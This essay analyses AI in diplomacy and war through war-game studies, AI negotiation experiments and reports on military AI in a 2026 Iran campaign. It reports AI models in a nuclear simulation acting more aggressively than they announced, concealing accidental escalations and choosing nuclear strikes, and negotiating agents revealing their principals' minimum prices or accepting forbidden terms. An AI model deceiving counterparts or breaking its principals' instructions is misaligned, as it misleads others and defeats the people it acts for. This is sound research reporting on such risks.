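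### A nuclear crisis in 21 games

That game comes from *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), a King's College London study. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. The seven scenarios included a test of alliances, a race for rare minerals, fear of a first strike and a threat to overthrow the government.

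On each turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted the other's next move, announced an intended action, and then chose an action, which could differ from the one announced. They chose at the same time, from 30 options described in words. Eight were concessions, ranging from symbolic gestures to complete surrender, and one was a return to pre-crisis positions. Eleven ranged from diplomatic protest to all-out conventional war, and ten ranged from a nuclear warning to the destruction of the enemy's cities.

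No model chose a concession. The mildest option any chose was a return to pre-crisis positions, which made up about 7 percent of moves.

GPT-5.2's behavior changed most with the circumstances. In games without a set deadline, it was cautious and lost all four of its games against the other models. In games with a deadline of 12 to 20 turns, it won six out of eight and always crossed the line that Payne labels tactical nuclear use. A government that had tried it only in open-ended talks might have thought it too timid, then been surprised by its behavior as a deadline approached. Real negotiations often have deadlines, such as the end of a ceasefire.

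The games with deadlines also had different scenarios, so Payne acknowledges that he cannot fully separate the effect of time from that of the scenario. But he reports that GPT-5.2 held back in earlier rounds of the first-strike scenario, when the game did not enforce the deadline, which suggests that time pressure had some effect of its own.

An opponent would have had trouble relying on the models' messages. At low levels of conflict, Claude did what it had announced 84 percent of the time, but at higher levels, 60 to 70 percent of its actions went further than it had announced. Gemini did what it had announced only half the time overall.

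The game also included accidents, in which a model's choice was replaced with a more aggressive one and only that model was told. Accidents occurred in 18 of the 21 games. No model told its opponent that an escalation had been unintended, although the prompts raised the possibility, and models tended to interpret the other side's accidents as deliberate. In a real crisis, disclosing an accident could be very valuable.

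### What the 95 percent counts

In 20 of the study's 21 games (95 percent), at least one side made at least one move at or above the level of a limited nuclear strike. The exception was GPT-5.2's game against itself, which lasted 40 turns without either side going further than saying it was considering nuclear weapons. Press reports have often claimed that the models chose nuclear weapons 95 percent of the time, which mistakes a share of games for a share of decisions. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026), a guest commentary, makes much the same claim.

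The share of individual moves at that level was much lower. Payne counts 28 that were followed by another turn. Even if both sides also made such a move in the last turn of every game, the total would be 70 of 658 moves, or about 11 percent.

The "tactical nuclear use" category also includes two options in which a state only threatens the enemy's cities, so the share of games in which someone fired a nuclear weapon could be below 95 percent. The category apparently includes accidents too. Three moves in the tournament ended in strategic nuclear war, but two of them were less extreme choices by GPT-5.2 that the accident rule raised to the maximum. The third was a deliberate choice by Gemini.

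Even the corrected figures are alarming, since no government has used a nuclear weapon since 1945. Nuclear escalation also worked poorly as a threat, as opponents backed down after only 4 of the 28 moves.

### Whether the game rewards escalation

The rules of Payne's game favour aggression. The side that takes the more escalatory action in a turn gains territory in proportion to the difference, and the side with enough territory wins. Fighting wears down both sides' forces, but those losses do not count against the winner. Threats against cities also gain less territory until somebody has used a nuclear weapon, so a player that wants to gain more from such threats has a reason to carry out a lower-level nuclear strike first.

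If the costs of war did not count in the running example, fighting would be worth 50 to each state, and the range of divisions both would accept would shrink from 40 to 60 down to an equal split. The game is close to this case, and it gives the two sides no way to sign a binding settlement, so the models' refusal to concede is weak evidence that they would reject a good deal in a real negotiation. But the rules did not force the models to escalate, since GPT-5.2 held back under the same rules for dozens of turns while it was losing.

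The wording of some scenarios also encouraged escalation. In one, the models were told that success required decisive nuclear action before the opponent was ready. In another, they were told to consider every option when the alternative was national annihilation.

Payne anticipates the objection that his Cold War setting primed the models. He replies that the models need some recognisable context, that each model played both countries, and that models with the same instructions behaved very differently. The last point shows that the instructions did not fully determine the outcome, but the same wording could still have made all three models more aggressive, each from a different starting point.

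A related objection is that the models were imitating nuclear thrillers. Payne suggests that they may have learned from Cold War strategists who treated small nuclear weapons as usable. He argues, however, that if Cold War cues had driven the results, the models would have managed escalation as carefully as the real leaders did. But much of the writing about nuclear crises, in both strategy and fiction, is about crises that go wrong, and a model imitating it would escalate too.

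AI Frontiers objects instead that the scenario would never happen, because no leader would hand over the most important decision of his life. US law calls for a human in the loop on nuclear decisions, and the American and Chinese presidents agreed in 2024 that AI should never have the authority to launch. Payne agrees that nobody proposes to let language models make nuclear decisions, but he is concerned about their growing use in choosing targets, judging how an opponent will escalate and communicating in a crisis. An AI delegate would do the last two even without access to weapons, and its influence would depend on how much officials relied on it.

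### Other crisis tests

Earlier studies found similar tendencies with different rules, so Payne's result does not depend entirely on his scoring. In 2024 Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues ran simulations in which a single language model controlled all eight countries. They tested five models, including GPT-4, that are now several generations old. Each model ran ten times in each of three scenarios: a neutral situation, the aftermath of an invasion and the aftermath of a cyberattack. The models chose among 27 actions, from negotiating to launching nuclear weapons, over 14 turns. All five escalated in ways that were hard to predict, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons.

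In its 2025 Critical Foreign Policy Decisions benchmark, CSIS gave seven models 400 short scenarios about escalation, intervention, cooperation and alliances, and had them choose from a fixed list of responses. Qwen2 72B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemini 1.5 Pro recommended significantly more escalation than GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Models also often recommended milder action for China and Russia than for the United States and Britain.

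A government should not assume that a model that scores well on such a questionnaire will also behave well over a whole crisis. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was among the more restrained models in the CSIS test, while its successor, Claude Sonnet 4, was one of the most aggressive in Payne's game. The models and tasks both differ, so this does not prove that Claude became more aggressive.

Few of these studies include people, so it is hard to tell how much of the escalation comes from the models and how much from the game. A 2024 study by Lamparth and colleagues did, comparing language models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. According to Payne, the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts and highly sensitive to how the researchers framed the scenario.

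### What the tests leave out

*The Foreign Policy AI Evaluation Gap* (Pozniak and Sania, 2026) reviews public research on how well AI performs in foreign policy. The two Harvard researchers screened 79,954 records from 2018 to April 2026, mostly by title and abstract, and found 12 relevant papers. Five tested AI on tasks close to real statecraft, including the studies by Rivera and Lamparth and the BorderLines test of territorial claims in different languages. The other seven used stand-ins, such as the board game Diplomacy.

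The count of twelve is probably too low. The five direct tests include neither Payne's study nor the CSIS benchmark, although Pozniak and Sania cite the benchmark. Governments and their suppliers may also have run classified tests. Even with a few more papers, a state deciding whether to trust an AI delegate would have little public evidence to consult.

The existing tests also measure a narrow part of the job. Pozniak and Sania point out that they usually score one or two things, such as price or the rate of agreement, and rarely assess whether a deal would last. They seldom measure whether a negotiator builds trust or handles an impasse well. Records of actual negotiations would be the best material for a realistic test, but they are also the material states are least willing to release.

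Pozniak and Sania want researchers to test smaller tasks, such as mapping each party's interests, spotting signs of escalation, checking a draft's wording, or tracking compliance with an agreement. They would compare people alone, AI alone and the two together, and return responsibility to a human official at each step. This would be a sensible way to find out whether AI makes a good analyst. Researchers would learn much less about whether it makes a good delegate, because a delegate has to combine these tasks over weeks while an opponent tries to mislead it.

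Staying within a mandate is the most important skill for deciding how much authority to give a delegate, but it has been tested the least. Payne's game did not test it, because the models played leaders, who set their own limits. In the house sale, the models playing sellers had instructions, and three of the four models often broke them by revealing their minimum price.

A government could test whether an AI delegate follows its instructions by setting a minimum acceptable offer and counting how often the delegate accepted less, revealed the minimum or made a forbidden threat. To be 95 percent confident that breaches happen in fewer than one negotiation in 1,000, it would need about 3,000 trials with no breaches. The result would apply only to opponents and pressures like those tested, and a hostile state would look for others.

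## What happens when one side has the better negotiating AI

Suppose A and B both use AI delegates to negotiate, and A's is better. As long as their military prospects stay the same, the better delegate can only affect where they settle within the range that gives A between 40 and 60.

### What skill is worth

Economists often describe unequal bargaining power with the asymmetric Nash solution, which extends a rule that the mathematician John Nash proposed in 1950. Under Nash's original rule, the solution is the division that maximizes the product of the two sides' gains, where a side's gain is how much better the deal is for it than its disagreement point. If A receives x, A gains x − 40 and B gains 60 − x, so the product is largest when they split equally.

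The asymmetric version gives A's gain a weight *w* between 0 and 1, and B's gain a weight of 1 − *w*. The solution is the x that maximises (x − 40)^w × (60 − x)^(1 − w). At that x, A's and B's gains are in the ratio *w* to 1 − *w*, so A receives 40 + 20*w*. With equal weights of 0.5, A gets 50. If a better delegate raises A's weight to 0.65, A gets 53. Even a weight of 1 would give A only 60, the top of the range.

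The weight covers everything that helps a party in the negotiation, including patience and good information as well as skill. When the parties are dividing a single thing, the weight is the share of the available gain that A gets. Several experiments with AI negotiators measure this share, so their results are easy to apply to the example.

Negotiating skill affects only how the two sides divide the 20 points, out of 100, that a war would destroy. If each side would lose 30 points in a war instead of 10, the range would run from 20 to 80, and the same rise in A's weight would gain it 9 points instead of 3. A gap in negotiating skill therefore matters most between states that would lose the most by fighting.

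### Project Deal

In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), 69 of the AI company's employees let its Claude models trade their belongings for them. Each had a $100 budget. Claude interviewed them in December 2025 about what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices, and how they wanted their Claude agent to bargain. The agents then advertised, haggled and closed deals on the company's chat platform for a week, without asking the employees to approve anything.

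Anthropic ran four versions of the market in parallel. In two, everyone's delegate was Claude Opus 4.5, the company's most advanced model at the time. In the other two, each person had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model, instead. The employees did not know how the markets differed until they had completed a survey. Anthropic then revealed that one of the all-Opus markets was the real one, and people exchanged the goods. That market had produced 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

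The stronger model got better prices both as seller and as buyer. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more on average than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. These differences are substantial, given a median price of $12 and a mean of about $20. People with Opus also completed about two more deals each. In one case, the same seller's broken folding bicycle went to the same buyer for $65 when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did. Telling a delegate to bargain aggressively had no statistically significant effect on prices after Anthropic controlled for the higher asking prices that aggressive sellers set.

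People with the weaker model did not seem to notice their disadvantage. Participants rated the fairness of deals from 1 (unfair to one party) to 7 (unfair to the other), and the average was 4.05 for deals made by Opus and 4.06 for those made by Haiku. Twenty-eight participants had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other. Of these, 17 ranked their Opus results higher and 11 ranked their Haiku results higher, a split that could easily be due to chance.

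A government would find such a loss even harder to detect. If B accepted 47 when a delegate as capable as the other side's would have got it 50, B would still be better off than in a war, and it would never see the same talks repeated with a better delegate. It might therefore see no reason to replace its delegate.

The evidence on prices is stronger than the evidence on what people noticed. Twenty-eight people are too few to rule out a real preference for Opus. An average near the middle of the fairness scale can also result from deals that were unfair in opposite directions. And people may overlook a couple of dollars on second-hand goods, while a foreign ministry would examine a border treaty line by line.

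Anthropic describes the project as a pilot with self-selected participants. They were Anthropic employees trading with colleagues in a friendly market and rating their own company's models. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in showing that a better model is worth paying for. The price estimates cover only completed sales, so they may overstate Opus's skill at haggling if it was also better at finding good opportunities.

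### Other contests between unequal models

*When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) measured how models divided the profit from a supply contract. A seller who can make a product for $30 negotiates with a retailer who will charge $60 for it. Only the retailer knows whether demand is high or low. They must agree on a quantity and a total payment within ten rounds, or both get nothing.

When OpenAI's GPT-5.2 sold to the weaker GPT-5-mini, it earned $931 on average and captured about 65 percent of the joint profit. With the roles reversed, GPT-5-mini earned $680 and captured about 48 percent. GPT-5.2 did better as a seller partly because it held out longer before agreeing. The difference of 17 percentage points would be worth 3.4 points to A in the running example.

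GPT-5.2 sellers also captured 62 percent against buyers using the same model, so the capability gap does not account for all of the 65 percent. The experiment made buyers the less patient side more often than sellers, which probably helped sellers in general.

Patience affected the buyer's share more than the choice between these two models did. Liang and Xu told both sides how quickly each side's profit would shrink with every round of delay, with the more patient side's profit shrinking more slowly. Across these pairings, the buyer's share ranged from about 26 percent when the seller was much more patient to about 67 percent when the buyer was much more patient. That difference would be worth about 8 points in the example.

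A government can tell its delegate to bargain as if it had all year, even if an election is a month away. In the experiment, however, both models received each side's level of patience as a fact. A real opponent could check the election calendar and doubt that the government is willing to wait.

The most capable model overall may not be the best negotiator. Alibaba's flagship, Qwen3-Max, captured only 27 percent of the profit when it sold to the flagship models of OpenAI and Google. A government choosing an AI negotiator should therefore test candidates against the models they are likely to face, although it may not know which model its opponent will use.

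*The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) found that the choice of model mattered more for sellers than for buyers. Nine models negotiated the prices of real products, including electronics, vehicles and property. Changing the seller's model moved the average discount by up to 14.9 percentage points when GPT-3.5 was the buyer, while changing the buyer's model moved it by only 2.6 points when GPT-3.5 was the seller. Compared with sales in which DeepSeek-R1 played both sides, weaker sellers received 9.5 percent less on average, and weaker buyers paid about 2 percent more.

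One possible reason is that bargaining started from a published retail price, which the seller had to defend. If so, a state that holds disputed territory might lose more from a weak delegate than a state that claims it. But Project Deal found nearly equal effects for buyers and sellers, so the difference may come from how this test was set up. The test also included some very weak models, such as GPT-3.5. A government could now download a much better model for free, so it need not accept a gap that large.

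### When only one side uses AI

In *PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5 negotiated with business students who were finishing a negotiation course. In bargaining over the price of a property, GPT-5 captured 60.3 percent of the available gain, which would give A about 52 in the example. In negotiating a job offer with several terms, the students captured 53.8 percent, but they had just been coached in this type of negotiation, and the difference could be due to chance.

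The coaching may explain the better result, but a skill advantage can also be worth less when there are several issues to trade. In the earlier example of land and fishing waters, A takes the land and B the waters, and each gets 70 by giving up something it values at only 30. To get more, A would have to take some of the waters, and B would lose 2.33 points for every point A gained. Under the asymmetric Nash solution, the deal would change only if A's weight exceeded 0.7, so a weight of 0.65 would bring A nothing extra. But if A could demand money instead, the two would have 140 to divide, and a weight of 0.65 would bring A 79.

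An AI delegate could also try to change what the other side believes. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in online conversations about British policy. The AI systems shifted people's views 4.6 percentage points further than elite debaters did, even though the debaters had prepared and could win cash prizes. In another experiment, people could donate part of a £1 bonus to charity. AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for professional fundraisers.

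The advantage seems to come from the amount of information AI can produce. The AI systems wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. An AI limited to human length and speed did no better than debaters who had trained against the AI. The number of factual claims in a conversation also predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims.

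Diplomats could defend themselves quite easily against this kind of persuasion by agreeing to limit the length and speed of messages, or by taking a proposal home for their own staff to check. Hackenburg and colleagues did not test experienced negotiators, and their participants had little to lose by changing their minds. The effect on attitudes also fell from 12.9 to 1.9 percentage points when the researchers surveyed participants again five to ten months later. A government that needs months to ratify a treaty might reconsider before it is bound.

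Openly using an AI delegate may itself put a side at a disadvantage. In *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining* (Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri, 2026), groups of three people divided points, and any two could agree on a split. All the players were human, but the researchers presented some to the others as AI. In mixed groups, those players earned about 18 percent less, and the gap was about the same when the instructions described them as acting for a human. Most of the gap came from worse terms in the deals they joined, and a smaller part from others leaving them out.

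If A's gain shrank by 18 percent for the same reason, A would get 50.7 instead of 53, which would cancel most of its advantage. This estimate is rough because the experiment used a simple game with American online participants. Officials negotiating a treaty would have more reason to disregard the label.

A could avoid the penalty by having a human speak and using its AI only for private advice, but might then lose some of the benefit. In *Choose Your Agent* (2026), 243 people bargained in groups of three and could use the same AI as an adviser, a coach or a delegate. The AI's proposals created more joint gain than people's own. But people who used it as an adviser or coach often changed or ignored its suggestions, and went back to trading much as they would have without it.

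### How far this applies to states

In the supply-contract experiment, both sides got nothing if they failed to agree, whereas A and B can each expect 40 from war. That fallback protects the side with the weaker delegate only if the delegate knows its government's minimum and keeps to it. When Liang and Xu paired each model with itself, the strongest models never accepted a contract that would lose money for one side, but the weakest group did so in 19 percent of negotiations, despite explicit instructions not to. If B had such a delegate, A could end up with more than 60. A human official could prevent this by comparing the final terms with B's minimum.

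When a government has a good alternative to a deal, its delegate also has to use that alternative as leverage. In the house-sale experiment by Shah and colleagues, models tended to concede more when they were in the stronger position. A state with good military prospects could lose some of its bargaining advantage by leaving the talks to a model like that. States can also suspend negotiations and return with a different team, which the delegates in Project Deal could not do.

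Ratification limits what a skilled delegate can achieve. Suppose B's parliament will reject any treaty that gives A more than 52. The range of possible deals is then 40 to 52, and with a weight of 0.65 A gets 47.8, less than the 50 it would have got with no advantage and no parliamentary limit. The economist Thomas Schelling made the general point in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that a negotiator who cannot concede more can sometimes get better terms. But B's parliament may also reject a deal that A cannot improve, and the two sides would then go to war.

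Most of these experiments also end when the two sides reach an agreement, but neighbouring states have to keep dealing with each other. In *PieArena*, models that captured a larger share of the gain tended to get worse reputation scores from another AI that read the transcripts. A government whose delegate wins 3 extra points on a border could lose more than that in later talks on trade or water if the other side remembers how the delegate behaved. None of these experiments tested this between governments.

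Mistakes about the bargaining range could matter more than skill at bargaining within it. Suppose A's delegate convinces B that A would win a war with probability 0.6, when the true probability is still 0.5. B now expects only 30 from fighting and might accept 35, leaving A with 65, which is more than the 60 A could get if B knew the true probability. But once B's analysts found the error, B would have a reason to break the deal, because it would be worth 5 less to B than war.

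AI could also mislead the government that uses it. If A's system persuaded its own officials that they had a 65 percent chance of winning, while B's officials put their own chance at 60 percent, A would demand at least 55 and B at least 50, so no division of 100 could satisfy both. In this example, there is no bargaining range whenever the two sides' estimates of their own chances add up to more than 120 percent, and better bargaining cannot create one.

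### How cheap AI could help small delegations

AI lets poorly staffed governments do work they could not do before, which may matter more than a capability gap. Climate talks, for example, can pack more than 120 agenda items into a few days, with over 100,000 pages of documents, according to the World Economic Forum's *How AI helps diplomats scale inclusion in global climate negotiations*. A large delegation can assign specialists to each subject, while a small one has to choose which meetings to attend.

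In July 2025, climate negotiators from nine African countries tried an AI system at the UN climate campus in Bonn. It asked them structured questions, pointed out perspectives they had overlooked and combined their contributions. Participants reported that it cut their coordination time by 60 percent, and 91 percent said they found insights they would otherwise have missed.

The people who run the startup behind the system wrote the article, and its figures come from feedback after the sessions. The figures do not measure whether any country got better terms. Still, small delegations lack time more than anything else, and AI summarises documents fairly well. The assistant that Singapore's foreign minister built for himself runs on a hobbyist's computer, so cost should not keep many governments from trying something similar.

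*PieArena* also has some evidence that weaker models can catch up. Zhu, Cui and colleagues gave models software that tracked what the other side seemed to want and planned each round. In talks over several issues, it moved ERNIE-4.5, a model from the Chinese company Baidu, from 12th to 7th place among 13 models, while the strongest models gained little. But the software made some models worse at arithmetic. Claude Sonnet 4.5's accuracy fell from 80 to 57 percent, so a ministry that used such a tool would need to check the tool's arithmetic.

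If this kind of help lowered A's weight from 0.65 to 0.55, B would recover 2 of the 3 points it had lost. But better negotiating help would not make up for weak military prospects.

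## How a military AI gap changes the terms of a settlement

In the running example, a better AI delegate cannot get A more than 60, because B would rather fight than accept such a deal. Better military AI changes what B can expect from fighting. Suppose AI raises A's chance of winning from 0.5 to 0.7, and both governments know it. War is then worth 0.7 × 100 − 10 = 60 to A and 0.3 × 100 − 10 = 20 to B, so the bargaining range moves from 40–60 to 60–80. The midpoint rises from 50 to 70, which gains A 20 without a war, while even the best possible negotiator could have gained A only 10 in the old range.

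If the two sides split the difference, each percentage point added to A's chance of winning adds one point to A's settlement. Raising that chance from 50 to 53 percent would gain A 3 points, the same as using a delegate good enough to raise A's bargaining weight from 0.5 to 0.65.

### When AI changes the cost of war

Military AI can also change what a war costs. Lindsay (2024) points out in *The More Dismal Science* that AI could affect a state's power, costs, demands and uncertainty at once, and that these effects can work against each other. The table shows what changes in power and costs would do in the example.

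| What AI changes | War is worth to A | War is worth to B | Range for A's share | Midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 40 | 40 | 40–60 | 50 |
| A's chance of winning rises to 0.7 | 60 | 20 | 60–80 | 70 |
| Each side's cost falls from 10 to 4 | 46 | 46 | 46–54 | 50 |
| Only A's cost falls, from 10 to 4 | 46 | 40 | 46–60 | 53 |
| B's cost rises from 10 to 20 | 40 | 30 | 40–70 | 55 |

If the losses each side expects from war fall by the same amount, the midpoint of the range of acceptable settlements doesn't change, but mistakes about who would win become more likely to prevent a deal. Suppose two governments are dividing something worth 100, and each thinks it has a 55 percent chance of winning all of it in a war. If fighting would cause each of them losses worth 10, each demands at least 45, and they can still agree. If the losses would be worth only 4, each demands at least 51, and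 no division can satisfy both.

AI may not reduce the losses from war. Robots can keep a state's own soldiers out of danger, but Lindsay notes that both sides in Ukraine have used drones to wear each other down. If AI increased both sides' expected losses in this way, the range of settlements they both prefer to war would widen.

Lindsay argues that fighting with machines does not show how much suffering a state would accept, so its enemy may attack civilians to find out. He cites evidence that militants subjected to drone strikes tended to attack civilians more. If so, a government that counted only its military losses would underestimate the war's harm to the country.

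AI may also raise the stakes of a dispute. Lindsay's example is Taiwan, which could matter more to the United States because of TSMC's role in supplying AI chips. If the costs of war stayed the same, the bargaining range would be a smaller share of what is at stake.

### Intelligence and targeting in the Iran war

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026, and US forces relied heavily on AI to choose what to strike. O'Connor (2026) reports in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that they killed Supreme Leader Ali Khamenei and hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, and hit 13,000 targets in the first month. They used the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that combines satellite images with other intelligence to find and rank targets. According to News' *US used AI-powered system to identify targets in Iran* (2026), which cites a Washington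 Post report, Maven and Anthropic's Claude model together proposed hundreds of targets with exact coordinates. One unnamed source told the Post that this had cut weeks of planning to nearly real time.

The number of strikes is fairly well established, but nobody has published a measurement of how much AI contributed to it. Newsmax's *AI at War* (2026) reports that the Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment on Maven's performance, and it assumes that the system played a central role. Republic World's *Maven Smart System Explained* repeats the popular claims that 20 soldiers using Maven did work that took 2,000 people in the Iraq war, and that targeting information that used to take 12 hours now takes less than a minute. The first claim compares an exercise with a real war. A fair test would compare two similar units planning the same strikes, one with Maven and one without.

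The war's results are less impressive than its pace. O'Connor reports that almost nine months after the war began, Iran was still striking US forces and the few oil tankers that risked passing through the Strait of Hormuz, and American support for the war was falling. By July the US commander, Admiral Brad Cooper, had reportedly told Washington that his forces had mostly run out of designated targets. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that leaders had confused the speed and scale of strikes with victory.

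In the example, striking more targets moves the range only if it makes A more likely to win or lowers A's costs relative to B's. The US campaign destroyed a great deal, but by late November it had not made Iran give in, and Iran could still impose costs through the strait. The United States might have done worse without AI, though we can't tell from a single war. Still, a government that based its new demands on the number of targets its AI could find would probably have asked for too much.

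US forces also used Claude in the operation that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, according to A News. AI may help more with a task that has a clear end, such as capturing one man, than with making a whole country concede.

Some evidence suggests that AI reduced American losses, but it comes only from a commander's account. *AI tool has ‘saved a lot of aircraft’ in Epic Fury* (Seck, 2026) quotes Lieutenant General Michael Conley, the head of Air Force special operations, on a tool his forces used against Iran. If he is right, the tool lowered the cost of war for the United States, which would improve the settlement terms it could get even if its chance of winning stayed the same.

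Targeting errors can hurt the side with the stronger military AI. On the first day of the war, a strike on a girls' school in Minab killed 156 civilians, 120 of them children. O'Connor writes that US officials have confirmed American involvement to several news organisations, and that reports blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. The Pentagon has not released its findings. Iran's ambassador to the United Nations has since cited American military AI in arguing that the war is illegal.

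In *Maven's dawn* (2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, Shabibi found no evidence that early US experiments with AI targeting in Somalia had reduced harm to civilians, although supporters of military AI often expect it to prevent civilian deaths.

### Planning speed

The best measurements of military AI come from DASH, a series of planning tests that the US Air Force ran in 2025. In the second test, people and software had to plan strikes on a set of targets with a given mix of aircraft and weapons. A human staff produced three plans in about 16 minutes, while the AI tools produced ten in about eight seconds, according to Militarnyi's *Artificial Intelligence Creates Battle Plans Faster Than Humans Can*. That is about 400 times as many plans per minute. But Major General Robert Claude told Breaking Defense (2025) that not all of the AI plans would have worked, and he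 expected people to keep checking them for the foreseeable future.

The third test, in September 2025, also measured quality. DVIDS's *Human-Machine Teaming in Battle Management*, the Air Force's own account, describes seven teams, six of them from industry, testing tools with American, British and Canadian operators. People typically took about 19 minutes, and 48 percent of their plans were viable. The AI systems were up to 90 percent faster, and 97 percent of the best system's plans were viable. Breaking Defense (2026) reports that at least one algorithm made fewer errors than the humans.

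That comparison somewhat overstates the AI advantage, because it sets the best AI system against typical human performance. The Air Force was also judging its own programme. Still, a rise from 48 to 97 percent is large, and the tools had only just been built. Elizabeth Frost, an Air Force research psychologist, told Dayton Daily News (*Air Force advances AI tools*) that the tools were "not perfect" but that, after two weeks, operators already thought them better than their usual methods.

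These figures count plans and don't measure success in battle. A staff that plans in seconds still has to wait for aircraft to refuel and crews to rest, and its enemy may be planning just as fast. The Air Force could estimate how much the tools would add to A's chance of winning by running the same war game many times with AI on one side, on both and on neither.

### Autonomous weapons and cyber operations

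Drones have already affected who holds territory. In an essay in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Fearon credits early use of drones with helping Azerbaijan conquer Nagorno-Karabakh and Ukraine hold back Russian advances. Human pilots flew most of those drones, so these cases are better evidence for the effect of drones than of AI. But Georgia Tech's *US Military Leans Into AI for Attack on Iran* (2026) notes that some drones in the war between Russia and Ukraine now use AI to find their targets, because jamming cuts the link to the pilot. When that link is cut, a drone might be useless without AI.

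When both sides have such weapons, Fearon guesses that they will favour the defender, since attacking troops have to expose themselves by crossing open ground. If so, the effect of an AI gap on a settlement would depend on who holds the disputed land, because an AI lead could help the state holding it keep it more than it would help a rival take it.

Fearon also expects AI to make it easier to break into an enemy's military networks. If both sides can do this, he suggests, neither can be sure that its systems will work in an attack, which could make both more hesitant to launch one. If only one side can do it, that side could switch off its enemy's communications and sensors just before an offensive. He is not sure that this one-sided advantage is realistic, or that the attacker could keep it secret.

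A model's score in a hacking test would not be enough to show how useful it would be in a war. Military networks are often partly cut off from the internet, and an attacker usually needs access to the right system at the right time. Commanders may also hesitate to make an offensive depend on a break-in that the defender could discover and fix the day before.

### How far ahead the leader is

*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) cites an estimate by Emberson that American models are about seven months ahead of those from China, the next closest country. The estimate does not cover the weapons and command systems that use these models.

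Much of the gap comes from computing power. Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, argues in his essay for the collection by Kreps and colleagues that other countries will stay close behind the United States, limited mainly by the computing power they have for adapting and running AI. A country that has the chips can use them quite soon. According to Finke, the fastest a frontier data centre has been built so far is about four months. A country could also steal a model, and Brundage cites RAND research finding that leading AI companies were years away from reliably protecting their work against skilled state attackers.

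Open-weight models narrow the gap for other states. If Chinese companies publish their best models, any state with suitable hardware can run AI only about seven months behind the American frontier. A small state with a weak army might therefore have quite good models.

Outsiders can compare only the models they can test. A developer might let its own government use its strongest cyber capabilities while blocking the public version from helping with attacks, and governments may also have classified systems. Comparing public models would then understate the gap that matters in a war.

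### From a better model to a better army

America's estimated seven-month lead over China in AI is short compared with the time a military takes to adopt new tools. The Pentagon launched Maven in 2017 as an experiment in sorting drone footage, and did not use it in a war on the scale of the Iran campaign until nine years later. The Air Force finished its 2025 planning tests in September. *USAF Sees Faster Decision-Making Speed in MASH ABMS Experiment* (Host, 2026) reports that it was still running trials of such tools eight months later, in May.

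Politics can also interrupt an army's supply of AI. In 2018, more than 3,000 Google employees signed a letter opposing the company's work on Maven, and Google did not renew its contract. Hours before the bombing of Iran began, President Trump ordered government agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology within six months, after a dispute over mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The military kept using Claude in the meantime because it had no replacement ready. An army can lose access to one of its country's best models for reasons unrelated to the model's quality, and an army that buys its AI abroad is even more exposed.

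The political scientist Michael Horowitz argued in *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010) that the spread of a military innovation depends on how much it costs and how far armed forces must reorganise to use it. AI software is cheap to copy, so by his argument, reorganisation should be the harder part. Fearon gives the example of a drone swarm. Even with a brilliant AI design, people still have to set up factories and then make thousands of small decisions about how the forces will use the swarm, and they will disagree about many of them.

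*War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (Lindsay 2023) explains why AI's success in business may not carry over to war. AI makes predictions, which are useful only with good data and people who know what they want from them. A ride-sharing company has records of a vast number of trips, and its passengers mostly want the same thing. Wars are rare and unlike one another, and once an army depends on AI, its opponent has a reason to plant false data or move the fighting somewhere the AI wasn't trained for.

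He makes a similar point about judgement. An AI system can learn to find more targets because an analyst can check whether each one was hit, but no one can check in the same way whether a strike brought a settlement closer. Feldstein makes a similar complaint about the Iran war.

Lindsay wrote in 2023 that war at machine speed "is just 10 years away, and it always will be". That prediction looks too confident after the opening of the Iran campaign. But he also expected AI to do best in the more office-like parts of war, such as logistics and intelligence analysis, and Maven fits that description fairly well.

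These obstacles do not always shrink the leader's advantage. The Georgia Tech article attributes American use of AI in war to decades of investment and experience. A rival could catch up with American models in seven months and still need years to train the people and build the networks to use them. Conversely, a state with slightly worse models could be ahead on the battlefield if its forces had spent those years at war.

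### Disagreement over who would win

A military advantage improves A's terms only if B believes A has it. Sarah Kreps, in an essay from the same collection as Brundage and Fearon, argues that uncertainty about AI is more dangerous than its power. Rivals can count missiles, but much of an AI system's strength comes from data, private code and computing clusters that outsiders cannot easily inspect.

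Suppose A and B are dividing something worth 100, and war would cost each side 10. AI has raised A's chance of winning to 0.7, but B still believes it is 0.5. A now demands at least 60 and B will give at most 60, so they can agree on only one division. If war cost each side 4, A would demand at least 66 and B would give at most 54, so they could not agree.

A could try to prove its strength, but Lindsay points out that many uses of military AI depend on surprise. Suppose A reveals its advantage and B's countermeasures cut A's chance of winning to 0.55. The range becomes 45–65, with a midpoint of 55, whereas A could have expected 60 from a surprise attack. A would rather fight than reveal its advantage and settle at the midpoint, even though war destroys 20.

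Mistaken confidence can do the same damage even when neither side is hiding anything. A government that has watched its AI produce ten plans in eight seconds may overestimate them, while its opponent, having read about the ones that would not work, may dismiss all ten.

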